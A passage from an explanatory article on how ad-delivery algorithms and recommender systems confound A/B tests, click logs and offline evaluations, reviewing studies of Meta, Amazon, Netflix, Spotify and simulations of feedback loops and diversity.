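| Conversions | 16.8% | 14.4% | 8,173 |
| Leads | 21.9% | 22.9% | 1,227 |
| Engagement | 24.5% | 27.6% | 20,865 |
| Traffic | 26.3% | 28.8% | 16,035 |

Matching the settings reduced the imbalance most when the goal was awareness, under which Meta tries to reach many people regardless of what they are likely to do. It did not reduce the imbalance when the goal was clicks or other engagement, and these goals generate the most behaviour to learn from.

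The researchers next looked for awareness tests that compared two still images and showed them about once per person. Only three tests qualified. None of their differences exceeded 0.2, and about 5% were statistically significant, as expected by chance. A search of the previous two years found 17 more tests, in which 2.8% of differences exceeded 0.2. One of the researchers had also run a five-ad test with similar settings, restricted to Facebook's news feed, and it showed no sign of imbalance either. These 21 tests suggest that an advertiser can greatly reduce divergent delivery, but they can't establish how often the method works.

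Four of the study's five authors have ties to Meta. Robert Moakler, Poppy Zhang and Shawndra Hill are employees who own stock in the company, and Gordon Burtch works there part-time. The fifth, Brett Gordon, is a professor at Northwestern University who also holds a position with Amazon. Meta has an interest in advertisers trusting its tools, and outsiders can't repeat the checks on embeddings. But the study also provides the first large-scale evidence that Meta's A/B tests reach unbalanced audiences.

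### The dispute over personality-matched ads

Divergent delivery was central to a dispute over whether ads work better when they match people's personalities. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, reported that they do, based on three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted people who had liked pages associated with particular traits. Liking "Stargate", for example, was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

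The first campaign advertised a beauty retailer to women. Those who saw an ad matched to their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, though no more likely to click. The second promoted a crossword app and matched ads to people's openness to new experiences. People who saw a matching ad were 1.31 times as likely to install the app, but the effect was mainly among people low in openness. In the third, the researchers rewrote an ad for a puzzle game to suit an introverted audience, and people clicked on the new version at 1.3 times the rate of the standard one.

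In 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson argued that Facebook's ad optimization could have confounded these results. Facebook might have shown the matching and mismatching ads to different people within the same personality group. A matching ad could then sell more because Facebook showed it to people who were more likely to buy, even if the match persuaded nobody. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz's team accepted that ad-optimization algorithms could threaten field studies in general, but argued they were unlikely to explain this pattern of results.

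The published totals don't show whether matching ads to personality caused the extra sales. In the beauty campaign, introverts made 121 purchases after the matching ad and 62 after the mismatching one. Each ad reached about 762,200 introverts, but audiences of equal size can still contain different kinds of people. In the crossword campaign, the audiences also differed in size. Among people low in openness, the matching ad reached 18,210 and the mismatching ad reached 8,926. The best evidence for Matz and colleagues' conclusion is that matching ads sold more to both introverts and extraverts in the beauty campaign, so the result can't simply be due to one ad being better than the other. But Facebook could still have produced this result by finding likelier buyers for the matching ad in each group. To rule that out, researchers would need to know much more about who saw each ad than Facebook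 tells advertisers.

### Flaw or intended feature?

Burtch and colleagues answer criticism of A/B tests by saying that divergent delivery is intentional. An advertiser who plans to run the winning ad on Meta wants to know how it will perform with Meta's targeting, so the joint effect of the ad and the targeting is the right quantity to measure. In *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, Braun and Schwartz (2025), who are among the critics, advise advertisers with that aim to keep using the tests. They object to using the results to draw general conclusions about what customers respond to.

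Companies and researchers often treat experiments on advertising platforms as evidence of what people respond to. Braun and Schwartz describe a Fortune 500 company that runs online A/B tests of ideas and applies the results to its television advertising. In *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests*, Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 published marketing studies that used such tests and found that most wrongly presented them as randomized experiments.

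The two sides disagree about whether an outsider can separate the effect of an ad's content from the effect of its delivery. Braun and Schwartz argue that advertisers can't turn off divergent delivery, and that platforms have little reason to let them because divergent delivery makes ads more profitable. They also warn that two audiences can match in age and gender but differ in ways the platform does not report. Burtch and colleagues reply that careful settings can keep the imbalance small. Other researchers had tried this earlier, but their audiences still differed in age and gender. Burtch and colleagues think a likely reason is that those researchers let Meta decide where each ad appeared, for instance on Facebook or Instagram.

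The evidence supports a limited version of Meta's position. With simple image ads and an awareness goal, an experimenter may be able to estimate how content affects the people it reaches. Burtch and colleagues suggest that outsiders test whether the ads' audiences differ in age and gender, and treat any t-statistic above 1.5 as a warning. They acknowledge that audiences that pass this check may still differ in other ways, and advise against treating any single A/B test as definitive.

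### Precautions in a study of Facebook comments

Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, studied how the comments under a post affect later readers. They first advertised posts on five racial justice issues to about 135,000 people, with Facebook set to maximize engagement. Facebook's A/B tool randomly assigned people to the posts, but Facebook's algorithm decided who actually saw each one, so Donati and Song did not treat differences in engagement between the issues as effects of content.

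For the main experiment, they showed a single post about environmental justice to about a million people. One group saw it without comments, and the others saw it with two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. The researchers took several precautions against divergent delivery:

- They gave every version the same budget and launched all of them at once.
- They told Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking engagement.
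- They aimed to show the post only once to each person.
- They spent enough over several weeks to reach nearly everyone in the chosen areas.

The last precaution addresses the cause of the problem most directly, because an algorithm that must show an ad to nearly everyone can do little to select who sees it. By the researchers' most conservative estimate, the campaign reached over 95% of the potential audience. If that is right, the experiment comes close to measuring the effect of content on everyone in those areas.

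The audiences for the four versions were almost identical in age and gender, and cost about the same to reach. But Donati and Song could not check other traits, and their estimate of coverage depends on Meta's figures for audience size. People also saw the post 1.12 times on average, above the limit of about 1.04 that Burtch and colleagues used to select their most balanced tests.

Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised the rate of reactions, comments and shares by about 43%, and the rate of clicks on the post's link by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect on either rate. The 43% figure is imprecise because only about 0.02% of people, roughly 50 per version, reacted, commented or shared.

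Donati and Song also ran a survey experiment in which people could donate to the organization behind the posts. Opposing comments reduced donations by 7.2%. A system that treated clicks and replies as approval would therefore have counted opposing comments as increasing support for the organization, but the survey suggests that they reduced it.

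## How can a recommender's choices be mistaken for its users' preferences?

A recommender is designed to show people things they already like. If someone has watched many cooking videos, the system will offer more, and the person will probably click on some. The person's taste for cooking explains both why the system chose those videos and why the person clicked, even though the clicks look like a response to the recommendations. Taste is therefore a confounder in the log of any recommender that works reasonably well.

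An analyst who treats clicks on recommendations as a plain record of preference will overlook the recommender's part in producing them, but crediting the recommender with every click will overstate how much it changed people's behaviour.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, describe a shopper who opens Amazon's page for winter gloves, notices a recommended winter hat and clicks on it. Someone buying gloves may well want a hat too, and might have searched for one without the recommendation. In that case, the recommendation only saved the shopper a search, and the researchers call the click a convenience click. A causal click would not have happened without the recommendation.

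To separate the two, they used browsing records from people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their history. The records ran from September 2013 to May 2014 and covered 23.4 million visits by 2.1 million users to 1.38 million Amazon products. Amazon's web addresses contain a code for how the visitor reached the page, so the researchers could tell clicks on recommendations from searches and other direct visits. About 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendations.

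The researchers then looked for products whose traffic suddenly surged while direct visits to the product recommended beside them stayed flat. Direct visits had to stay flat because the event behind a surge can also raise interest in the recommended product. When the writer George Saunders appeared on a television show to promote a new book, for example, viewers may have become interested in his older books as well, so some of those who clicked on recommendations for the older books would have found them anyway.

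The reasoning starts from an equation for the number of clicks on a recommendation:

clicks = ρ × (visits − w) + σ × w

Here w is the number of visits by people who might have gone on to the recommended product without any help, and σ is the share of them who would have done so. The causal click rate, ρ, applies to everyone else. If demand for the recommended product is constant, w is the same before and during the surge. Subtracting the earlier clicks from the later ones then removes every term that contains w, which leaves

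ρ = extra clicks on the recommendation / extra visits to the product

Suppose, with invented figures, that the gloves page normally gets 100 visits a day and 10 clicks on the hat, a click rate of 10%. One day it gets 1,100 visits and 40 clicks, while direct visits to the hat's page don't change. The 1,000 extra visits brought 30 extra clicks, so the causal rate is 3%. At that rate, 100 visits would produce 3 clicks, so at least 7 of the usual 10 came from people who would have found the hat anyway.

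### What the surges showed

Sharma and colleagues counted a day as a surge if a product's visits were at least five times its median, five times the previous day's figure and five times the previous week's average. They found 4,774 surges affecting 4,126 products.

They could not observe demand for the recommended products directly, so they used direct visits as a stand-in. Their main analysis included only surges during which direct visits to the recommended product varied over the week by no more than 30% of the surge's size, and about 90% of surges met this rule. A stricter rule would have come closer to the assumption of constant demand, but it would also have favoured recommended products that hardly anyone visited, which would have lowered the estimate.

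The causal click rate was about 3%. The researchers applied each product's rate to its traffic in the week before the surge and found that at most about a quarter of the clicks on recommendations were causal, so at least 75% would probably have happened anyway. If the same share held across the whole site, recommendations would have caused about 8% of visits to product pages instead of 30%. The researchers cite an experiment on a Latin American shopping site with a similar result, in which recommendations increased page views per user by 5% to 9%.

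The method measures the behaviour of people who arrive during surges, who may differ from regular visitors. If they browse less, for example, the 3% estimate is too low. E-books were also overrepresented among the surging products. Amazon chose these recommendations to suit the product on the page, not the person viewing it, so the share of causal clicks could be quite different in a personalized feed.

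*Split-door criterion* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2016), a later paper by the same team, introduced a method that does not need surges. It uses 15-day periods in which visits to a product and direct visits to a recommended one rose and fell independently. In more than 7,000 such cases, the causal click rate was 2.6%, compared with 9.6% from counting clicks across all pairs of products. Depending on the product category, 50% to 80% of the traffic credited to recommendations would have happened without them. The method assumes that anything that makes people want the recommended product also leads some of them to visit it directly. The study uses the same Amazon records, so it supports the first estimate for Amazon but provides little evidence about other sites.

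This result is partly reassuring for value learning, because most clicks on recommendations may express wants that people already had. The remaining clicks happened only because Amazon put a certain product on the page. Those shoppers may have liked what they saw, but we can't tell from the log what they would have clicked on if Amazon had shown something else. The study also measured only visits to product pages, not purchases, because Amazon encrypted the purchase pages.

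### Taste and targeting in personalized systems

Netflix does personalize its recommendations. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled what about 2 million US users watched over 35 days. They used a version of the formula for choices from a set, in which a title's score is the user's taste for it plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. With this model, they asked why a user who gets a recommendation for a title is more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. They divided the difference into three parts:

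- Selection accounts for 51.3%. The users whom Netflix picks would be more likely to watch the title even without the recommendation.
- Exposure accounts for 6.8%. This is the effect of recommending the title to an average user.
- Targeting accounts for 41.9%. A recommendation has a larger effect on the users whom Netflix picks than on an average user.

If users who were recommended a title were 10 percentage points more likely to watch it than users who weren't, about 5 points of that gap would remain if Netflix had recommended the title to no one. About half the gap therefore comes from users' tastes and the rest from the recommender, so attributing all of it to either one would overstate that one's effect by about a factor of two.

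The split depends on the model. Zielnicki and colleagues assume that, among users and titles that Netflix's system treats as similar, the remaining differences in what it recommends are effectively random. They checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix made some kinds of titles more prominent. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles correlated at 0.86 with the actual shifts. This is good evidence that the model captures how people substitute one title for another, but it doesn't test the three shares directly. The model also gives a title the same bonus for every user, so the targeting share comes largely from the shape of the formula, in which a fixed bonus raises the probability of viewing by a larger amount for someone already inclined to watch. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with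 a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

KuaiRand, a public log of short-video viewing, allows a more direct comparison because the system occasionally replaced a recommended video with a random one. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, compared ordinary and random showings for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 34% of a video in the ordinary log and 13% when the video was random. The order of the 38 content categories by share watched changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between the two logs (1 would mean an identical order). For clicks the correlation was only 0.44, so an analyst who ranked categories by clicks in the ordinary log would get an order that only loosely matched the one from random showings. Zhang and colleagues warn that the two logs are not matched trials, since a user may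 have seen the ordinary and random videos at different times, in different positions and in different moods. The gap between 34% and 13% therefore doesn't cleanly measure how well the system matches videos to people.

### Why offline tests favour models like the old one

Developers usually test a new recommender on old records before they try it on users. They hide some of the recorded ratings or clicks, train the new model on the rest, and score it by how high it ranks the hidden items that people liked. But people mostly rated what the old system had shown them. If the new model recommends a film that a user would love but never saw, the log contains no rating for the film, so the recommendation doesn't raise the model's score. These offline tests therefore favor models that imitate the old system, because the items they recommend are more likely to have ratings.

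*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026), a paper about choosing artwork and previews for each title, reports that evaluating a new model on ordinary logs systematically underestimates its performance whenever it disagrees with the system that produced the log. Netflix's engineers therefore test models on a small share of traffic for which a randomized rule picks the artwork.

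Most researchers outside such companies have only ordinary logs. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, examined how much a few heavily promoted items can affect a test's result. They estimated how likely the old system was to show each item, then split the records into two groups, one for the few most-exposed items and one for the rest. Each row of the table shows one of three pairs of models they chose as examples. A higher score means the model ranked the items people liked nearer the top.

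| Data | Ordinary test, A / B | Most-exposed items, A / B | All other items, A / B | Randomly chosen items, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.373 / 0.369 | 0.695 / 0.418 (4 items, 1% of ratings) | 0.339 / 0.350 | No data |
| Yahoo! (music) | 0.270 / 0.266 | 0.622 / 0.330 (5 items, 8% of ratings) | 0.218 / 0.250 | 0.169 / 0.172 |
| Coat (shopping) | 0.245 / 0.244 | 0.612 / 0.434 (5 items, 7% of ratings) | 0.199 / 0.215 | 0.248 / 0.264 |

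In the MovieLens data, model A scores higher on the ordinary test because it is much better at ranking four films. Model B is better on the other 3,445, which received 99% of the ratings. The Yahoo! and Coat data include ratings of items that researchers picked at random, so they can be used to check which model is really better. Model B was better in both datasets, although the margin for Yahoo! was small.

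Jadidinejad and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox and compare it to the kidney-stone study, but the resemblance is loose. In the kidney-stone study, the overall result reversed the result in both groups, whereas here the model that wins overall also wins in one of the two groups. The ordinary test gives a handful of items more influence than their share of the ratings justifies.

The researchers then ranked 104 models with both the ordinary test and the random items. The two rankings put roughly 81% of pairs of models in the same order on the Yahoo! data, but only about 60% on the Coat data, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers proposed scoring the two groups of items separately and averaging the scores in proportion to the number of ratings, which raised agreement with the random items to about 86% and 64%. The simpler remedy of leaving out the most-exposed items raised it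 to about 86% and 75%. For some shorter lists of recommendations, the proposed method had no significant advantage over the ordinary test.

The study also has a weakness in how it measured exposure. The data did not include what the old systems had shown, so the researchers estimated it from how often people had interacted with each item. This estimate can't distinguish items that attracted many ratings because a system promoted them from items that people went looking for. The study shows that a few popular items can determine the result of an offline test, but not how much of their popularity the old recommender caused.

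*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) found even larger disagreements when it compared offline tests with much fuller records of what people liked. For films, 51 MovieLens users had judged a large pool of recommendations. At best, the offline tests put about 70% of pairs of models in the same order as these judgements. For short videos, the study used the KuaiRec dataset, in which 1,411 users had watched nearly all of 3,327 videos. There the offline tests agreed on only about 20% to 40% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The old recommender may not be the main reason, because the KuaiRec records were not in chronological order and some of the models treated viewing time as if it were a rating. The study did not separate these causes.

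### When the platform records everything

Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) show in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that ordinary engineering can cause confounding even at a company that runs its own recommender and has a record of every fact the system used to choose an item. This happens when the system uses a fact about users to decide what to show, and engineers then leave that fact out when they train the next model.

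Their first simulation uses 400,000 samples and follows a team from Day 0 to Day 5. Each user has two recorded features with five possible values each, and the system chooses among ten items. Every evening, the team trains a model on that day's log. The next day, the system shows each user the item with the highest predicted click rate, except for a share of the time when it chooses an item at random.

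Here is a smaller version with invented figures. Readers of a news app differ in only one of two features. The first feature is age group, which is the same for all of them, and the second is whether they follow sport, which half of them do. If everyone saw a certain match report, 20% of sports fans and 2% of the others would click on it, or 11% overall. If everyone saw a certain recipe, 12% of each group would click on it. The system chooses one in ten of its recommendations at random.

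| Day | Who sees the match report | Its click rate in the log | The recipe's click rate in the log | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A random half of readers | 11% | 12% | 11.5% |
| 1 | A few readers, at random | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | Mostly sports fans | 19% | 12% | 16% |
| 3 | Nearly everyone | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| 4 | A few readers, at random | 11% | 12% | 12% |

After Day 0, the team trains a model that uses only age. Leaving out interest in sport does no harm, because it didn't affect who saw what. The model correctly ranks the recipe higher, and the system shows it to almost everyone on Day 1. That evening the team adds interest in sport to the model. On Day 2, sports fans get the match report, the others get the recipe, and the click rate rises.

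The team then decides that the second feature isn't worth the extra engineering and goes back to the method that worked on Day 1. But 95% of the people who saw the match report on Day 2 were sports fans, so its click rate in the log is 19%. A model given only readers' ages predicts that rate for all of them. On Day 3, the system shows the match report to nearly everyone, and the click rate falls below its Day 1 level. Because an interest in sport no longer affects who sees what, the Day 3 log is accurate again, and the system goes back to showing the recipe on Day 4. In Merkov and colleagues' simulation, the click rate likewise fell on Day 3 and recovered over the next two days.

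An A/B test can make the error last. In a second simulation, one group of users got a model with only the first feature, another group got a model with both, and the team trained the two models on a combined log. The simpler model did worse for as long as the test ran. In the news app, even after the simpler model has shown the match report to nearly everyone in its group, the other group's sports fans keep its combined click rate at about 14%, above the recipe's 12%. The simpler model therefore makes the same mistake every day. Assigning users to the groups at random doesn't prevent this, because the groups affect each other through the training data.

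In this case, the shared log puts the simpler model at a disadvantage. Shared data can also favour the model already in use. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games company Roblox, report in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) that A/B tests often underestimate a new model when most of the available data come from users of the existing one.

Splitting a system into modules can also cause confounding. A shop might multiply one model's predicted probability of a click by another model's predicted probability that the click will lead to a sale. If separate teams build the models with different features, each model learns from a log that the other's features helped to shape. Adding a feature to the click model can then improve that model but make the sales model less accurate. Merkov and colleagues derived this from a causal diagram and did not simulate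 it. They call this kind of confounding pervasive but acknowledge that they are speculating. They infer it from the lack of published precautions, because companies rarely disclose how they train their models.

They suggest several precautions. A team can train each model in an A/B test on its own group's log alone, though this gives each model less data. After removing a feature, the team can wait until the training data no longer includes the affected days. It can also use the recorded feature to reweight the log to match the population, as in the earlier example of the two clips. For the match report, this gives (20% × ½) + (2% × ½), or the correct 11%. An outside developer can't make this correction if their copy of the log leaves out readers' interest in sport.

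## What happens when a recommender is retrained on behaviour it influenced?

In the news-app example, the worst error lasted only a day, because showing the match report to nearly everyone produced an accurate log. A feedback loop can also produce lasting errors, because the recommender's later choices stop it from collecting the records that would correct them.

### One round at a time

Suppose 30% of listeners would like song A and 35% would like song B. A simple system always plays the song with the higher like rate in its log.

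1. The system plays each song to ten people.
2. It records three likes for A and two for B. This is ordinary bad luck, since a song that 35% of people like will get two likes or fewer from ten listeners about a quarter of the time.
3. It retrains on these records and ranks A first.
4. It plays A to the next thousand people, and about 300 of them like it.

The estimated rates from the log are now about 30% for A and 20% for B, so the system keeps playing A. Further rounds make the estimate for A more precise but add no information about B. If chance had made B look better instead, the system would have played B more and soon learned its true rate. A loop like this corrects overestimates but can leave underestimates in place indefinitely.

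The loop can also hide differences between people. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes two hypothetical users, one who likes drama and horror and another who likes drama and science fiction. The system happens to show both of them a drama first. Both rate it highly, so the system shows them more dramas, which they also rate highly. Their ratings are sincere, but the two users look identical in the log, although showing them a single science-fiction film would have revealed the difference.

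### A simulated community

Outsiders can rarely watch a platform's loop run for long, and nobody can observe users' true preferences directly, so most research on loops uses simulations. Several later studies build on the one by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. In their model, the utility of an item to a user has two parts:

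V = P + Q

P is the part the user knows about before choosing, and Q is the part the user doesn't know. The platform knows neither. Each user picks the item with the highest value of

n^−0.8 × P

where n is the item's place in the recommended list. The first factor is 1 for the top place and about 0.16 for tenth place, so the known utility of an item in tenth place must be more than six times that of the top item before the user will pick it instead.

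Each simulated community had 100 users. In every interval, ten new items arrived and each user picked one item, never the same one twice. Chaney and colleagues compared six ways of ranking the items:

- Popularity ranked items by how many people had picked them.
- Content filtering matched items' attributes to each user's past choices.
- Social filtering used the choices of people connected to the user.
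- Matrix factorization described each user and item with a short list of numbers inferred from everyone's choices.
- A random order served as one benchmark.
- An "ideal" system that knew every user's true utility served as the other.

The results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds. The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 intervals, but the two schedules it describes last 100 each. In the first, the algorithms trained once, after 50 intervals, and then made recommendations for another 50. In the second, they started after ten intervals and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

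Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users' behaviour was by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number at least one had picked. Two users who have each picked 20 items, 10 of them the same, score 10/30, or about 0.33. Even the ideal system produces some overlap, because people share tastes, so the researchers defined homogenization as overlap beyond that level.

When the algorithms trained only once, users became slightly too alike and then drifted back to the ideal level. When they retrained in every interval, all but the random one made similar users' behaviour more alike than the ideal system did. This excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Randomly paired users also became too alike, most under the popularity ranking and least under content filtering.

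Under every algorithm, users who got less utility tended to be more homogenized. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most, because a short list of numbers describes their tastes poorly.

Preferences never change in the simulation, which makes the result easier to interpret because any convergence must be in behaviour alone. Real recommendations might also change the preferences themselves.

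The simulated users also know, on average, about 98% of an item's utility before they pick it, so nearly all their mistakes come from the order of the list. People usually know much less about a film they haven't seen, so a good recommendation could help real users more than simulated ones, and a bad one could mislead them more.

The limited supply of items also complicates the comparison between single and repeated training. A model trained once could recommend only items that existed when it was trained, and users could not pick an item twice, so its influence may have faded partly because it ran out of good suggestions.

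### Is feedback the cause?

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt this simulation in *Simulation as Experiment* and found that the result depends on how users are paired for comparison. Chaney and colleagues had paired each user with whoever the algorithm currently treated as most similar. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true preferences, a difference of one line among hundreds in their code. With this pairing, users behaved less alike under matrix factorization and content filtering than under the ideal system.

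Both definitions are reasonable, and the two results may be compatible. The algorithms may have given the same items to users who looked similar in the log and different items to users who shared tastes. The finding about randomly paired users doesn't depend on either way of matching users.

To isolate the effect of feedback, Krauth and colleagues compared a matrix factorization model that learned from responses to its own recommendations with the same model trained on responses to randomly chosen items. They needed this comparison because an algorithm that describes users crudely can make their recommendations too alike even if it learns from perfect data. They ran both versions in two simulations, one based on film ratings and one that reproduced Chaney and colleagues' setup.

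In the film world, feedback made users' recommendations more alike. In the reproduction of Chaney and colleagues' world, feedback seems to have reduced homogenization, since the model that learned from random items homogenized users more than the one that learned from its own choices.

This result doesn't directly refute the earlier one. Chaney and colleagues compared each algorithm with an ideal recommender, so their measure includes every source of excess similarity, and they measured what users picked instead of what the system recommended. But this result does mean that homogenized behaviour alone doesn't show that a feedback loop caused it. Krauth and colleagues conclude that the type of model and the amount of data can sometimes matter more than feedback.

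### A correction for the loop

Krauth and colleagues also proposed a correction called causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), a form of inverse propensity scoring. Earlier ratings can influence the next recommendation only through the system's current estimates of what users like. The platform has those estimates, so it can calculate how likely it was to make each recommendation. CAFL then gives less weight to responses the system was very likely to collect and more to those it was unlikely to collect.

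Many systems never recommend the same item to the same person twice, so after the first time the probability falls to zero, and one divided by zero has no value. CAFL gets around this by reusing the response from the round when the recommendation was still possible. If the system makes one recommendation per round, the weight of a record is

weight = N/(N − s) × [(t − s) + (N − t)/(N − s + 1) × 1/p]

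where N is the number of possible pairs of a user and an item, s is the round in which the system made the recommendation, t is the current round, and p is the probability that the system would make that recommendation in round s.

Suppose there are 10 users and 10 items, so there are N = 100 user-item pairs, and ten rounds have passed. In round 2, 99 pairs remained. If the system chose among them at random, p was 1/99 and the record from that round gets a weight of 100. If the system instead had a 50% chance of choosing that pair, the weight is only about 10. When every choice is random, all records get the same weight, as they should, because there is no feedback loop to correct.

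The correction has four main requirements:

- The analyst must know the probability of each recommendation, which a platform can calculate but an outsider usually can't.
- Every user must have had some chance of getting every item in at least one round. A system that always shows its top-scoring items may never meet this condition.
- Recommending an item to one person must not affect how other people respond in the same round, or how that person responds to other items.
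- A person must respond to a given item in the same way whenever it appears, unless the analyst adds a model of how tastes change.

CAFL made predictions more accurate than uncorrected training in both simulated worlds, although training on randomly chosen items was usually more accurate still. CAFL reduced homogenization in the film world, where feedback had caused it, but increased homogenization in the other world. In a third test, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL cut the average squared error from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction. That test suited the method, because each of a user's 100 top-ranked items was only ten times as likely to appear as any other item the user hadn't seen. Krauth and colleagues did not test CAFL on a live platform.

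### Different winners in different runs

In the example of the two songs, another ten listeners might have made B the winner. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2021) studied how much such accidents matter when a system makes personal recommendations to many people.

The simulation had 4,000 users and 200 items. The system began with responses for 0.1% of all possible user-item pairs, or about 800 records. In each round it recommended one item to each user, recorded whether the user chose it, and then retrained. Users' choices depended on their tastes and on a general willingness to accept whatever was recommended, which the researchers could adjust.

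When the system always recommended the item it predicted each user was most likely to choose, an item could be very popular in one run and unpopular in another. Popularity was also a poor guide to how much users would have liked an item if everyone had tried it. Both problems were worse when users were more willing to accept any item. The runs differed in both their starting records and the users' tastes, but Burghardt and Lerman report that keeping tastes the same across runs made no significant difference.

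When the system recommended a random item some of the time, items' popularity became much more consistent between runs and matched users' tastes more closely, and the model's errors fell to a small fraction of their former level. Users also chose more items, because the system learned enough from the random recommendations to improve the others. The benefit was very small when users' willingness to accept an item varied at random from one item to the next.

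A real platform has only one history, so nobody can rerun it to check which of its hits owed their success to luck.

### The diversity paradox

Recommendations could broaden what each person consumes while narrowing what everyone consumes together, which researchers call the diversity paradox. For example, four listeners might each play a different song, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all of them to play only A and B, each listener hears two songs instead of one, but the group hears two instead of four.

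*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern in simulations based on Amazon purchases. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), by largely the same team, revised that interpretation. It simulated two years of behaviour with monthly retraining, using data from 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm. It tested eight recommender models and varied the adoption rate, which is how often people follow a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves.

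The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over all items and approaches 1 when a single item accounts for all consumption. In the Amazon simulations, raising adoption from zero to 100% increased the coefficient for total purchases from 0.71 to 0.95 under one model. The average overlap between shoppers' purchases more than doubled under three models. Results changed much less in the Last.fm simulations, where overlap rose by at most about 15%.

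At the end of the two years, individual listeners on Last.fm spread their consumption more evenly when adoption was higher, as the paradox predicts. But at any fixed adoption rate, individual consumption became steadily more concentrated over time. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the apparent gain in individual diversity illusory.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Comparing runs that differ only in adoption rate shows the effect of following recommendations, whereas the trend over time also includes whatever the simulated users would have done on their own. The reported decline occurred at every adoption rate used, including zero, where nobody follows the recommender. Simulated users who chose for themselves picked from a set in which 40% of the items were their own past favourites and another 40% were generally popular, so some repetition was built in.

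A version of the system that never retrains would help separate these effects. Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) included such a version in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*. They used phone location records to simulate where 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of four US metropolitan areas would eat over three years. Four algorithms suggested places within reach, and the simulated residents always followed the suggestions. Each algorithm ran in two versions, one that retrained every week on the previous four months of visits and one that trained only once.

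In a typical three-month period near the end of the simulation, 21% to 71% of the venues had no visits from residents with retraining, compared with 5% to 30% without it. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the unvisited venues, depending on the city and algorithm. As with song B, a restaurant dropped out of the training data after four months without a visit, and the system stopped recommending it.

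How retraining changed people's behaviour depended on the algorithm, however. An algorithm that recommended each person's usual places made people mix less with other income groups, while two that relied heavily on other people's visits made them mix more. Retraining strengthened both effects. The two algorithms that increased mixing also made residents' choices of venue 4.4 to 6.2 times as similar as in the real records.

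Moving less popular venues up the list reduced the number of empty venues in Boston by 54% to 75%. It also made the algorithms up to 15% less accurate at predicting past visits, so the change would have looked worse in an ordinary offline test.

### Measurements on live platforms

The simulations show that a loop can produce these effects under stated assumptions. Measuring them on a live platform is harder, partly because the groups in an ordinary A/B test can share training data, as in the news app. If one group's recommender finds a good video, the shared data can lead the other group's recommender to show it.

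In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues at Google (2023) solved this problem by dividing the videos as well as the users, so that each group of users could see only its own share of the videos. They ran the test on a short-video platform with billions of users. One group got the usual recommendations, and the other had some places in its feed reserved for new and little-watched videos.

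A video lost its reserved place once it had attracted a certain number of positive responses, and the researchers counted only the responses it received after that. After three months, the group with reserved places had about 50% more videos with over 10,000 further positive responses, and the increase was similar at thresholds of one million and ten million. The ordinary system had apparently been overlooking videos that many people would like. Part of the gain in the first weeks came from creators making more successful videos in response to the wider exposure.

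Evidence on diversity is mixed. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a two-week test of podcast recommendations on 852,937 Spotify users. Some users got personal recommendations, and others got the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. Personal recommendations increased listening by 28.90%. They also made the average listener's choices 11.51% less diverse, but raised diversity across users by 5.96% because listeners differed more from one another. This is the reverse of the diversity paradox, in which each person's choices become more diverse while people become more alike.

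The 11.51% figure is not a clean causal estimate, because it includes only people who played at least one podcast, and personalized recommendations changed who did. Spotify also didn't update the recommendations during the test, so the test measured personalization without a feedback loop.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a Netflix test that did include updates. It compared subscribers who kept an old version of the recommender with others who got every improvement released over 60 days in 2025, 8.56 million people in all. The improvements moved viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones. The researchers, all Netflix employees at the time, explain that a system with little evidence about a title tends to recommend hits instead, and that better algorithms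 need less evidence.

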